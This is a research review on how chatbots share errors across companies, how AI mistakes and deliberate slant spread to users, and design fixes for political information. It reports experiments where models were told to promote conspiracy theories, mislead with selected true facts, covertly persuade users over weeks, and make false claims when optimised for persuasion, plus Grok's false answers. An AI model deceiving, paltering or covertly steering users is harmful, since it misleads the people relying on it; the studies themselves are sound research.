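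After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. On HELM, the analysis implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Switching from one leading chatbot to another may therefore provide less independence than the different brands suggest.

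How much this weakens a second opinion depends on how often both models are wrong at once. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and they choose among wrong answers at random, both are wrong on 4% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose they struggle with the same questions, so both are wrong on 12%, and in those cases they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on HELM. When they agree, they are right only 91% of the time. That is still better than 80%, so the second opinion is worth having, but a shared answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent models.

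The same problem arises when one LLM grades another. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers to mark other models' work. Models less accurate than the grader usually scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. Models more accurate than the grader scored too low.

However, choosing models only for their differences isn't necessarily better. In the researchers' simulated job market, firms hired the best-rated applicants most reliably when each used one of the companies' latest models. These models made more similar errors than a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost diversity.

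### Monoculture, or just hard questions?

People can make the same mistakes without copying each other or learning from the same source. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. Two students each get every easy question right and a random half of the hard ones, so each scores 75%. Both will be wrong on about 12.5% of the questions, twice the 6% you would expect from their scores alone, because all their mistakes are on the hard half.

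Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this objection to the same two collections of answers. Nikhil Garg was also an author of the earlier paper, and Manish Raghavan of the one on hiring. They use a method from educational testing called item response theory. In simplified form:

chance that model *j* gets item *i* right = σ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability. Given these values, the method treats the models as independent and counts only agreement beyond what the values predict as monoculture.

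The models' errors still looked strongly correlated when the researchers gave every item the same difficulty, but most of the correlation disappeared when they let difficulty vary. For some pairs of models, the correlation became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model fails a question for the same reason, the question just looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the errors looked almost unrelated, although these models probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right. The researchers conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure when it exists. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of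 agreement.

For HELM, Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models are independent or just too similar for the test to show otherwise. The evidence from Hugging Face is clearer, because its models form two clusters that match developer and model family better than they match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They take this as a sign of some real monoculture. They recommend that researchers justify their baseline, include a varied set of models, and check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

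The dispute matters more for explaining shared errors than for deciding whether to trust two chatbots that agree. If both give the same wrong figure for the effect of a tariff, the person who asked is misled whether the question was hard or the models had learned from the same misleading articles. The baseline that allows for difficulty also treats each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong answer that nearly every model picks can count as difficulty too. That adjustment is reasonable for testing whether the models share something beyond the difficulty of the questions, but wrong for estimating how often a second chatbot catches the first one's mistakes.

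How to fix shared errors depends on their cause. If two companies' models fail because they learned from the same text, different training data might help. But if a question is hard because nobody has published good evidence on it, new models won't solve it.

Both papers rely mainly on exam questions, which have agreed answers and fixed options. Neither measures how often current chatbots with web access give the same false answer to a disputed political question. The disagreements between Grok and Perplexity on X show that such systems differ, but the comparison with fact-checkers didn't report how often both made the same mistake.

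### What a second model adds

The two-group illustration can also show what a second AI would change. Suppose each of two AIs has an error variance of 36, and both groups have a reliance of 0.5. Each group could consult a different AI, or both groups could consult both AIs and average the answers.

| | Each group's error variance | Expected squared belief gap | Error variance of the groups' average |
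|---|---|---|---|
| One AI for both groups | 34 | 50 | 21.5 |
| A different AI for each group, independent errors | 34 | 68 | 17 |
| Both AIs for both groups, independent errors | 29.5 | 50 | 17 |
| A different AI for each group, errors correlated at 0.5 | 34 | 59 | 19.25 |
| Both AIs for both groups, errors correlated at 0.5 | 31.75 | 50 | 19.25 |

Compared with sharing one AI, giving each group its own makes the two groups' average more accurate, but it leaves a larger gap between them and makes neither group more accurate. If both groups use both AIs, the average improves just as much, each group becomes more accurate, and the gap is as small as with one AI. A Republican who uses only Grok and a Democrat who uses only ChatGPT therefore benefit less from having two models than if each asked both.

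Adding models helps less when their errors are correlated. With a correlation of *c*, the average answer of *k* equally accurate models has an error variance of 36 × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*k*). If *c* is 0.5, using two models reduces the variance from 36 to 27 and using five reduces it to about 22, but adding more cannot reduce it below 18.

### Errors that more models can't fix

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Its theory covers models that sort cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who won't. It applies to chatbots only by analogy, but it distinguishes two causes of shared errors that call for different remedies.

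One cause is missing information. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and differs from everyone else in a way that matters. A random sample of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them. Ten models trained on a sample that missed the group could not learn the difference from it, and all ten could fail the same people. A sample of 500 would reduce the chance of missing the group to less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can make joint failure rare, and they warn that running many models without genuinely independent data gives "false security".

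The other cause is chance in training, which often starts from random settings and can produce different models from the same data. If most training runs on a given dataset would get a case right, several models trained on it are unlikely to all get it wrong. The paper proves this for methods whose answer on a given case rarely changes with the dataset when the random settings stay the same. Suppose a single run has a 10% chance of error on some case, and the answers from two datasets differ at most 1% of the time under the same random settings. Then for at least 90% of datasets, the chance that three runs all fail is at most 2.7%.

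Chatbots' mistakes about news events can have similar causes. When users asked Grok about the fake video of Tel Aviv's airport, it gave contradictory answers within minutes. Asking it several times would have exposed the problem without a second model. In the first hours after Charlie Kirk's killing, no reliable source had identified the gunman, so no number of chatbots could have supplied the right name. A second chatbot might have refused to name anyone or named somebody else, which would at least have been a warning.

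Dividing the data between models can help too. Each model may be less accurate because it learns from less data, but the models share fewer causes of error. For some problems, Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves of the data have a lower guaranteed rate of joint failure than one model trained on all of it and used twice. An AI company has little reason to do this with a chatbot, since customers judge each model by its own accuracy and competitors would train theirs on all the available data.

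Even separate training data may not keep errors independent if developers build on the same pretrained model. Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every product built on it fail on a certain question. Without the flaw, each product fails 1% of the time. Three products built on separate pretrained models would all fail together only about 0.1% of the time. If they share one pretrained model, they would all fail about 10% of the time, nearly as often as a single product. Truth Search and Perplexity are in roughly this position because Truth Search runs on Perplexity, and someone who compares their answers may think two companies have checked the facts independently.

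## When the intermediary is wrong, how far does the error spread?

The calculations about shared errors assumed that people adopt an AI's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. Several experiments have tested this by giving people an AI that is wrong, through either deliberate slant or honest error. Deliberate slant occurs when a company or government instructs a model to favour one side or to argue for something false. Honest error occurs when everyone involved wants the model to be right, but its training data were misleading or it guessed. Most of the experiments study deliberate slant, which researchers can switch on and off, but people who ask a chatbot about politics probably meet honest error more often.

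### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the method of the 2024 debunking experiments to promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. The 2,724 Americans in their three experiments each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory, chosen at random, so the experiments test deliberate slant.

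The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI system, which could search the web, rated the accuracy of the model's claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
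|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The experiments had no control group that talked about something else, so some of the change in belief might have happened anyway. But that can't explain why beliefs moved in opposite directions.

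Large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but in only 8% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading AI made many people somewhat more open to a theory, while the debunking AI led a smaller number to largely abandon one.

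People liked the misleading AI better than the debunking AI. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after talking to the misleading AI, compared with 0.37 after talking to the debunking one. They also said the misleading AI made stronger arguments and gave them more new information, but they rated the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them. A company that judged its chatbot by users' ratings could therefore choose the version that misled them.

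The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them and had them talk to another AI, which had read the whole exchange and rebutted the false claims. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to about 6 points below where it had started, and by 14.6 points in the second, to about 3 points below the start. But this correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what each person had heard, whereas someone misled by a chatbot at home may never learn that they were misled.

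Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half and left debunking almost as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it went through the facts, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory.

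Some of the harm remained because a model can mislead people with true statements, by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Psychologists call this paltering. In the third experiment, belief still rose by 8.2 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory, even though a fact-checker examining those claims one at a time would have found little wrong.

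### Why the most persuasive models make more mistakes

A model told to persuade, but not to lie, can still say many false things. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) studied this with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The researchers assigned each model a position to argue for, but most of the errors were not deliberate.

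The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training for persuasion also made models more persuasive, by up to 51%. Giving the model information about the person in advance added less than 1 point, so an AI doesn't need a different argument for each user to change opinions on both sides.

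The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to focus on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would make about 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average AI in the study made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

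The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. One model made more inaccurate claims when told to make information up, but it was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that packs in as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones and starts making false claims.

An ordinary update could make a chatbot that both parties use more persuasive and less accurate, even if nobody intended it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The two versions were probably the same size and differed in their later training, which OpenAI has not described in detail. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month, so a mistake could still be influencing people after the version that made it had been replaced.

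Newer models are persuasive too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

### Wrong answers that nobody planned

The best evidence on unintentional error comes from film trivia. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always answer "I don't know". People rarely write about such details online, so an LLM has little to learn from and tends to guess. The model in the study was wrong almost every time, though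 nobody had told it to mislead.

One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

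When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were more than twice as confident. Having money at stake made them consult the AI a little less, which probably explains why they gave more correct answers, but it hardly reversed the drop in "I don't know" answers. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like a summary above search results. With no money at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

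These experiments show how people respond when the AI is wrong. They don't measure how often it is wrong, because the researchers chose questions that the model would fail. How much people rely on the AI also depends on the subject. Reliance is high for a question about the colour of a film team's uniform because few people have an opinion about it. A Republican would have more reason to doubt an unwelcome answer about a Republican senator. But in the first hours after a shooting, when few people know anything, people could easily accept an answer like the name Grok gave after Charlie Kirk's killing instead of saying "I don't know yet".

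A second model would have helped with most of the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question.

### Catching a bias from other people's posts

People can also pick up an AI's bias without asking it anything, if other people use it to write. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a tool for improving posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) study how such tools might affect opinion across a whole social network.

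In one study, nine LLMs from five families rewrote human texts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original meaning. Software then scored how far each text was for or against its topic. The edits still tended to push texts in one direction, even though the researchers hadn't intended any change in opinion. When Google's Gemma improved short posts on a set of topics that included feminism and abortion, it made them more favourable to every topic except atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted texts the same way, so switching tools wouldn't remove the bias.

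Testing a chatbot's stated views could miss bias in its edits. When asked directly, the models gave favourable answers about atheism, but their edits tended to make posts about it less favourable. Software scored the texts, and human readers might see a smaller shift.

To work out what happens next, Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI to a standard model of opinion change, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people update their opinions in rounds:

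new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion they see others express

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight from 0 to 1 that people keep giving to the opinion they started with. Some people may influence a person more than others, in which case the average gives them more weight. The AI enters through the opinions that people see, because it edits posts before anyone reads them. In the simplest version:

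opinion others see = *m* × actual opinion + (1 − *m*) × ν

The AI edits every post, pulling it towards the position ν, which it treats as neutral. *m* is the share of the writer's actual opinion that remains after the edit. The AI acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and whose opinion stays fixed at ν.

In this example, two equally large groups have opinions on gun control, scored from 0 (against) to 100 (for). Group A starts at 20 and group B at 80. Everyone sees posts from both groups equally, and λ is 0.2. The AI edits each post so that the opinion it shows is 90% the writer's own (*m* = 0.9) and 10% a fixed score of 90. One round of editing therefore raises the average opinion readers see by 4 points, from 50 to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54.

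In the first round, group A moves to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 54 = 47.2. Without the AI it would have moved to 44. In the next round, the AI edits posts that its earlier edits have already influenced, so the bias builds up.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A without AI | 20 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Group A with AI | 20 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 55.4 |
| Group B without AI | 80 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
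| Group B with AI | 80 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 67.4 |
| Gap between the groups, with or without AI | 60 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Both groups end up 11.4 points higher than they would have without the AI, almost three times the bias of one round of edits. The gap between them is the same with or without the AI, so measuring only polarization would miss the shift.

When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the paper gives a formula for the shift:

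final shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)) × bias of one round of edits

In the example, the multiplier is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 2.9. If λ were 0.5, the multiplier would be about 0.9, and the final shift would be slightly smaller than the bias of a single round. Amplification depends on people giving little weight to their original opinions.

In simulations on part of Twitter's real network, with about 80,000 users and the measured biases of Gemma, opinions shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. But the simulations used invented opinions and an invented rule for how users update them. The simulated users also keep influencing each other about one subject, with no news, elections or personal experience to interrupt them. The simulations show how a small bias could grow, but they don't predict how much it will.

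The same researchers also examined X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to a post. They ran X's published instructions on 78 old posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the post and only 4% opposed it. The difference came mainly from one guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, they found no significant slant.

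That guideline doesn't mention abortion. X chose it deliberately, but may not have foreseen or wanted its effect on this subject. Outsiders can find it hard to tell deliberate slant from honest error, even when a company publishes its instructions.

### Have AI errors reached human forecasters?

The forecasting site Metaculus is a good place to look for real transmission of errors because it records what people predicted, when, and what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses its questions to study honest error in GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which each estimated the chances of 568 events. All three tended to overestimate those chances, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the earlier formula, averaging three equally accurate models with that correlation reduces the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors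 were independent.

Part of that correlation would exist even if the models shared no source. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability. As with hard questions, this means 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common.

To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' estimates, but this may be because people were learning the truth and the models were partly right. After adjusting for movement towards the actual outcome, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10-point gap between its earlier forecast and their estimate. The data fit anything from a small movement away from the models to 0.7 points towards them per 10-point gap, so the study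 found no clear influence.

This is weak evidence that people are safe. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of the three models. The timing is an even bigger problem. The study took its second measurement from the first forecast after February 1, 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out and before any of the three models existed, so it can't show how much forecasters rely on AI now.

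In the years before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors across five subject areas already had a 0.87 correlation with the errors the models would later make. On technology questions, both overestimated by about 25 points. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense, since LLMs learn from what people write. It suggests that AI may be most likely to confirm the mistakes people already make, so it could do harm without changing anyone's mind, just by agreeing with people when they check.

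### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Even a deliberately slanted AI can't persuade people about a subject that never comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly set the chatbot to argue against some users' opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants kept the normal version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

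Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. Covert persuasion had a clearer effect on a broader index of attitudes, but that effect was still only about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had heard anything about it from the chatbot. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% still never heard basic income mentioned. The messages people did hear were also too brief to have much effect. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings got over twice as many persuasive messages, but they were no more persuaded.

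Users noticed the slant only slightly. On five-point scales, those with the slanted chatbot rated it about 0.1 points more biased and were about 0.1 points less willing to keep using it. They trusted it as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could lose users by slanting its chatbot, but an effect this small might not discourage a determined owner from doing so.

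The trial is reassuring about deliberate slant on subjects that users don't raise. It is weaker evidence about mistakes in answers to users' questions, because the AI doesn't have to bring up the subject to make those. In a side experiment, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that favoured social media moved their attitudes about five times as much as the covert messages about basic income had, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later.

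Few people ask AI about any one political subject, which also limits how far an honest error spreads. If the 8% of US adults who told Pew they used chatbots for election information all got the same wrong answer and moved 12 points towards it, average opinion among all adults would move by about 1 point. Search summaries reach many more people, so a mistake in a summary might spread further than one in a chat, even if it persuades each reader less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a written AI message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

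### When would anyone notice?

Using an AI for longer doesn't reveal its mistakes unless people find out the right answers some other way. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an LLM. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

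When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, which was not a reliable difference. People started out trusting the AI and lost that trust only when they saw evidence against it.

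In politics, evidence that would expose an error often comes late or not at all. An official count tests a false claim about who won an election within days or weeks. A wrong estimate of what a tariff did to prices may never be tested as clearly, because economists must compare what happened with what would have happened without the tariff. To check the estimate, most people would have to ask an expert, a newspaper or another AI, and that source may have made the same mistake.

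A mistake is easier to catch when it hurts one side than when it suits both. Grok's false claim about Kirk's killer, for example, hurt Democrats. People can object only to errors they see, and most conversations with chatbots are private.

Sudden changes in a chatbot's answers are easier to notice than old biases. In May 2025, for example, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could catch subtler changes by asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly. This method works badly for a bias that was there from the start, because the answers don't change. Comparing different companies' chatbots doesn't help either if all their models share the bias.

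Even after someone notices the mistake, a correction has to reach the people who believed it. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that many of them would accept a correction that addressed what they had heard. But a newspaper that exposes a chatbot's error can't tell which of its readers received the wrong answer, and people who repeated the error to friends have spread it beyond the chatbot's users.

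The mistakes most likely to last are therefore ones that attract little attention, such as the preference for existing policies that six chatbots shared. That bias doesn't obviously harm either party, and no election or court ruling will reveal it.

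## Which design choices favour agreement without shared error?

A company that runs a shared intermediary can try to reduce its mistakes and can make the remaining ones easier to notice. The simplest measure is to instruct the model to use only accurate arguments, which cut the spread of conspiracy beliefs by more than half but still let the model mislead people with true statements. Researchers and companies have proposed at least seven more demanding measures. Some are supported by experiments and others only by arguments, and a few conflict with each other.

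### Give the model evidence that people have checked

An LLM that answers from memory may be out of date or guessing. One remedy is to search a collection of checked material and give the model the relevant parts before it answers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated since 2007. Fifteen LLMs from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek had to work out which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim.

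Each model received a macro F1 score between 0 and 1. For each of the six ratings, this measure combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims deserving that rating that the model correctly identifies. It then averages the six results, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 when fact-checking from memory. Models that reason at length before answering gained just 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and hardly ever cited a page. When models were given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score reached 0.90, up from 0.27 without them.

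That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the models mostly had to find the right summary and copy its rating. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim in question was among the six the database returned 98% of the time. This is useful when a politician repeats a claim that somebody has already checked, but it doesn't show how a model would handle a new claim. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may search better. Even so, search alone gave GPT-4o about three quarters of the improvement it got from search and summaries together.

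DeVerna and colleagues found that the search versions of GPT-4o cited mostly credible sources, but these leaned left. They placed websites on a scale from −1 (only Democrats shared them on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did), and PolitiFact scored about −0.3. PolitiFact can be accurate despite this score, but Republicans who distrust it may reject answers based on it. If both parties trust it, its mistakes will reach both. The study did not measure whether anyone believed the models' answers.

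Companies already use curated sources for questions with an official answer. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT took voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials, and live vote counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner in Claude that sends users to TurboVote, which Democracy Works also runs. A voter who checks ChatGPT's answer about a polling place against TurboVote may therefore be consulting the same organization twice. Live counts can also mislead while they are incomplete. A chatbot reading the Associated Press's feed at the wrong moment could have repeated the count that started the Los Angeles ballot rumour.

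### Say what is settled, disputed or unknown

A chatbot can also mislead people by stating a guess or an opinion as firmly as a fact. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should distinguish established fact, logical inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often mix up. They also want a system to explain why people disagree, such as when data are missing, and to recognize when scientists agree despite loud objections from a few.

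If asked about the shooting of Renee Good, such a system could describe what the video shows, list what investigators had not yet established, and explain the disagreement over lethal force without taking a side. This approach might have prevented Grok's confident false answers after Charlie Kirk's killing.

Marchal and colleagues propose this but don't test it. The closest evidence is the experiment after the Trump shooting, in which a model that urged people to wait for evidence made them less sure of their conspiracy theories. The film trivia experiments show the danger of having an AI offer a guess instead, since people who were offered one almost stopped answering "I don't know".

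Someone still has to decide which claims count as settled, and an accurate claim can still mislead. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, uses the slogan "killer vaccine" as an example. European data contain about one reported death for every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, but the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. A chatbot that marked the figure "settled" without explaining this could strengthen a false belief.

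Declining to settle questions of value would usually inconvenience few users. In a sample of 250,000 conversations described in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, or roughly one for every 50 election conversations. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they often have little other information.

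A chatbot could ask these voters what they care about and compare the candidates on those points. Even then, chatbots from different companies can make the same mistake, as when five models recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning Japanese voters.

### Ask both sides before publishing

Requiring approval from people who usually disagree has more evidence from real use than any other design choice here, because Community Notes applies this rule to both human and AI writers. The rule delays notes and prevents any from appearing on many of the most divisive subjects.

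A chatbot can't wait for a vote before answering a private question, but a company could have a panel from both parties approve its answers to the few hundred most common questions about an election, and mark those answers as approved. Nobody has tested whether voters would trust the approved answers more. The panel would be little help with breaking news, and its members might refuse to approve accurate answers that hurt their side.

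### Keep the substance the same but adapt the explanation

Personalization can give two people different facts in answer to the same question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) therefore sets a rule that ChatGPT may match a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should not depend on the question's political slant.

This rule, applied strictly, conflicts with tailored debunking, which worked much better after the Trump and Kirk shootings than giving everyone the same list of facts. A Democrat who thinks the attempt on Trump was staged needs evidence that the attack was real, while a Republican who suspects an inside job needs evidence about the security failures, so neither would learn much from the other's conversation.

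The conflict is smaller if the rule covers conclusions and important counterevidence, but not every detail. Both users should get the same answer if they ask whether the shooting was staged, and neither answer should omit a fact that would change the conclusion. Auditors could check this by adding the same ten factual questions to the end of many conversations and comparing the answers. They would also need to read the full conversations, because a chatbot can give the right final answer after a very selective account.

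Adapting to someone's argument is different from adapting to their identity. Information about the person added little persuasive effect in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a chatbot could probably ignore a user's party and still debunk well, as long as it responded to what the user wrote. No experiment has tested whether such a chatbot would bring the parties closer together.

### Show where several models differ

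A second model can reveal that an answer is in doubt, provided that both parties see both answers and the models don't make the same mistake.

Models can disagree. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97%, and the two agreed less than 10% of the time.

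OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this objection, since ChatGPT hardly ever recommended a candidate to real users. The test shows the models' answers when they are forced to choose, which differ from what they normally tell voters.

Seeing both recommendations would at least show voters that the answer depends on which company they ask. But a partisan could keep the answer they liked. Differences over facts are more useful, because the user can check the sources behind each answer.

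Counting how many models agree can also mislead. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes the Swedish study, in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Five models landed in the middle, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. Displaying "five of six models agree" would make the middle position look well supported. But most of the companies seem to aim for neutral, inoffensive texts, so the agreement may partly reflect a shared idea of what is safe to publish.

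The case for showing both parties several models rests on calculations and tests of models, not on experiments with voters. Running several models would also cost more and give people more to read.

### Show the sources and let people object

People can correct an error more easily if they can see where it came from. Marchal and colleagues want an AI to list its evidence, explain how it chose its sources and say how much weight it gave to conflicting ones. It should also state what would make its conclusion wrong. An AI estimating a tariff's effect on prices might say that its estimate would be wrong if foreign suppliers had cut their own prices.

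They also point out that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible story about an answer it reached in some other way. Sources and instructions are more useful because outsiders can check them. For example, researchers used X's published instructions to trace a slant in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion to a single guideline.

An AI company that keeps records of conversations can also find the people who received a wrong answer and send them a correction, which a newspaper can't do. Such corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments, but a message that arrives two weeks later might do less. Keeping the records also puts users' privacy at risk.

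If users can contest answers, organized groups can contest accurate ones, as the Telegram campaigns against Community Notes show. A company should therefore use complaints to decide which answers to check, but should not judge an answer's accuracy by how many complaints it receives.

### Test whether the model treats both sides alike

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, but they measure different things. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

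- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political view
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when several views are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

In a 2025 bias evaluation, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Neutral questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones. OpenAI's election page, updated in October 2026, still refers to this evaluation.

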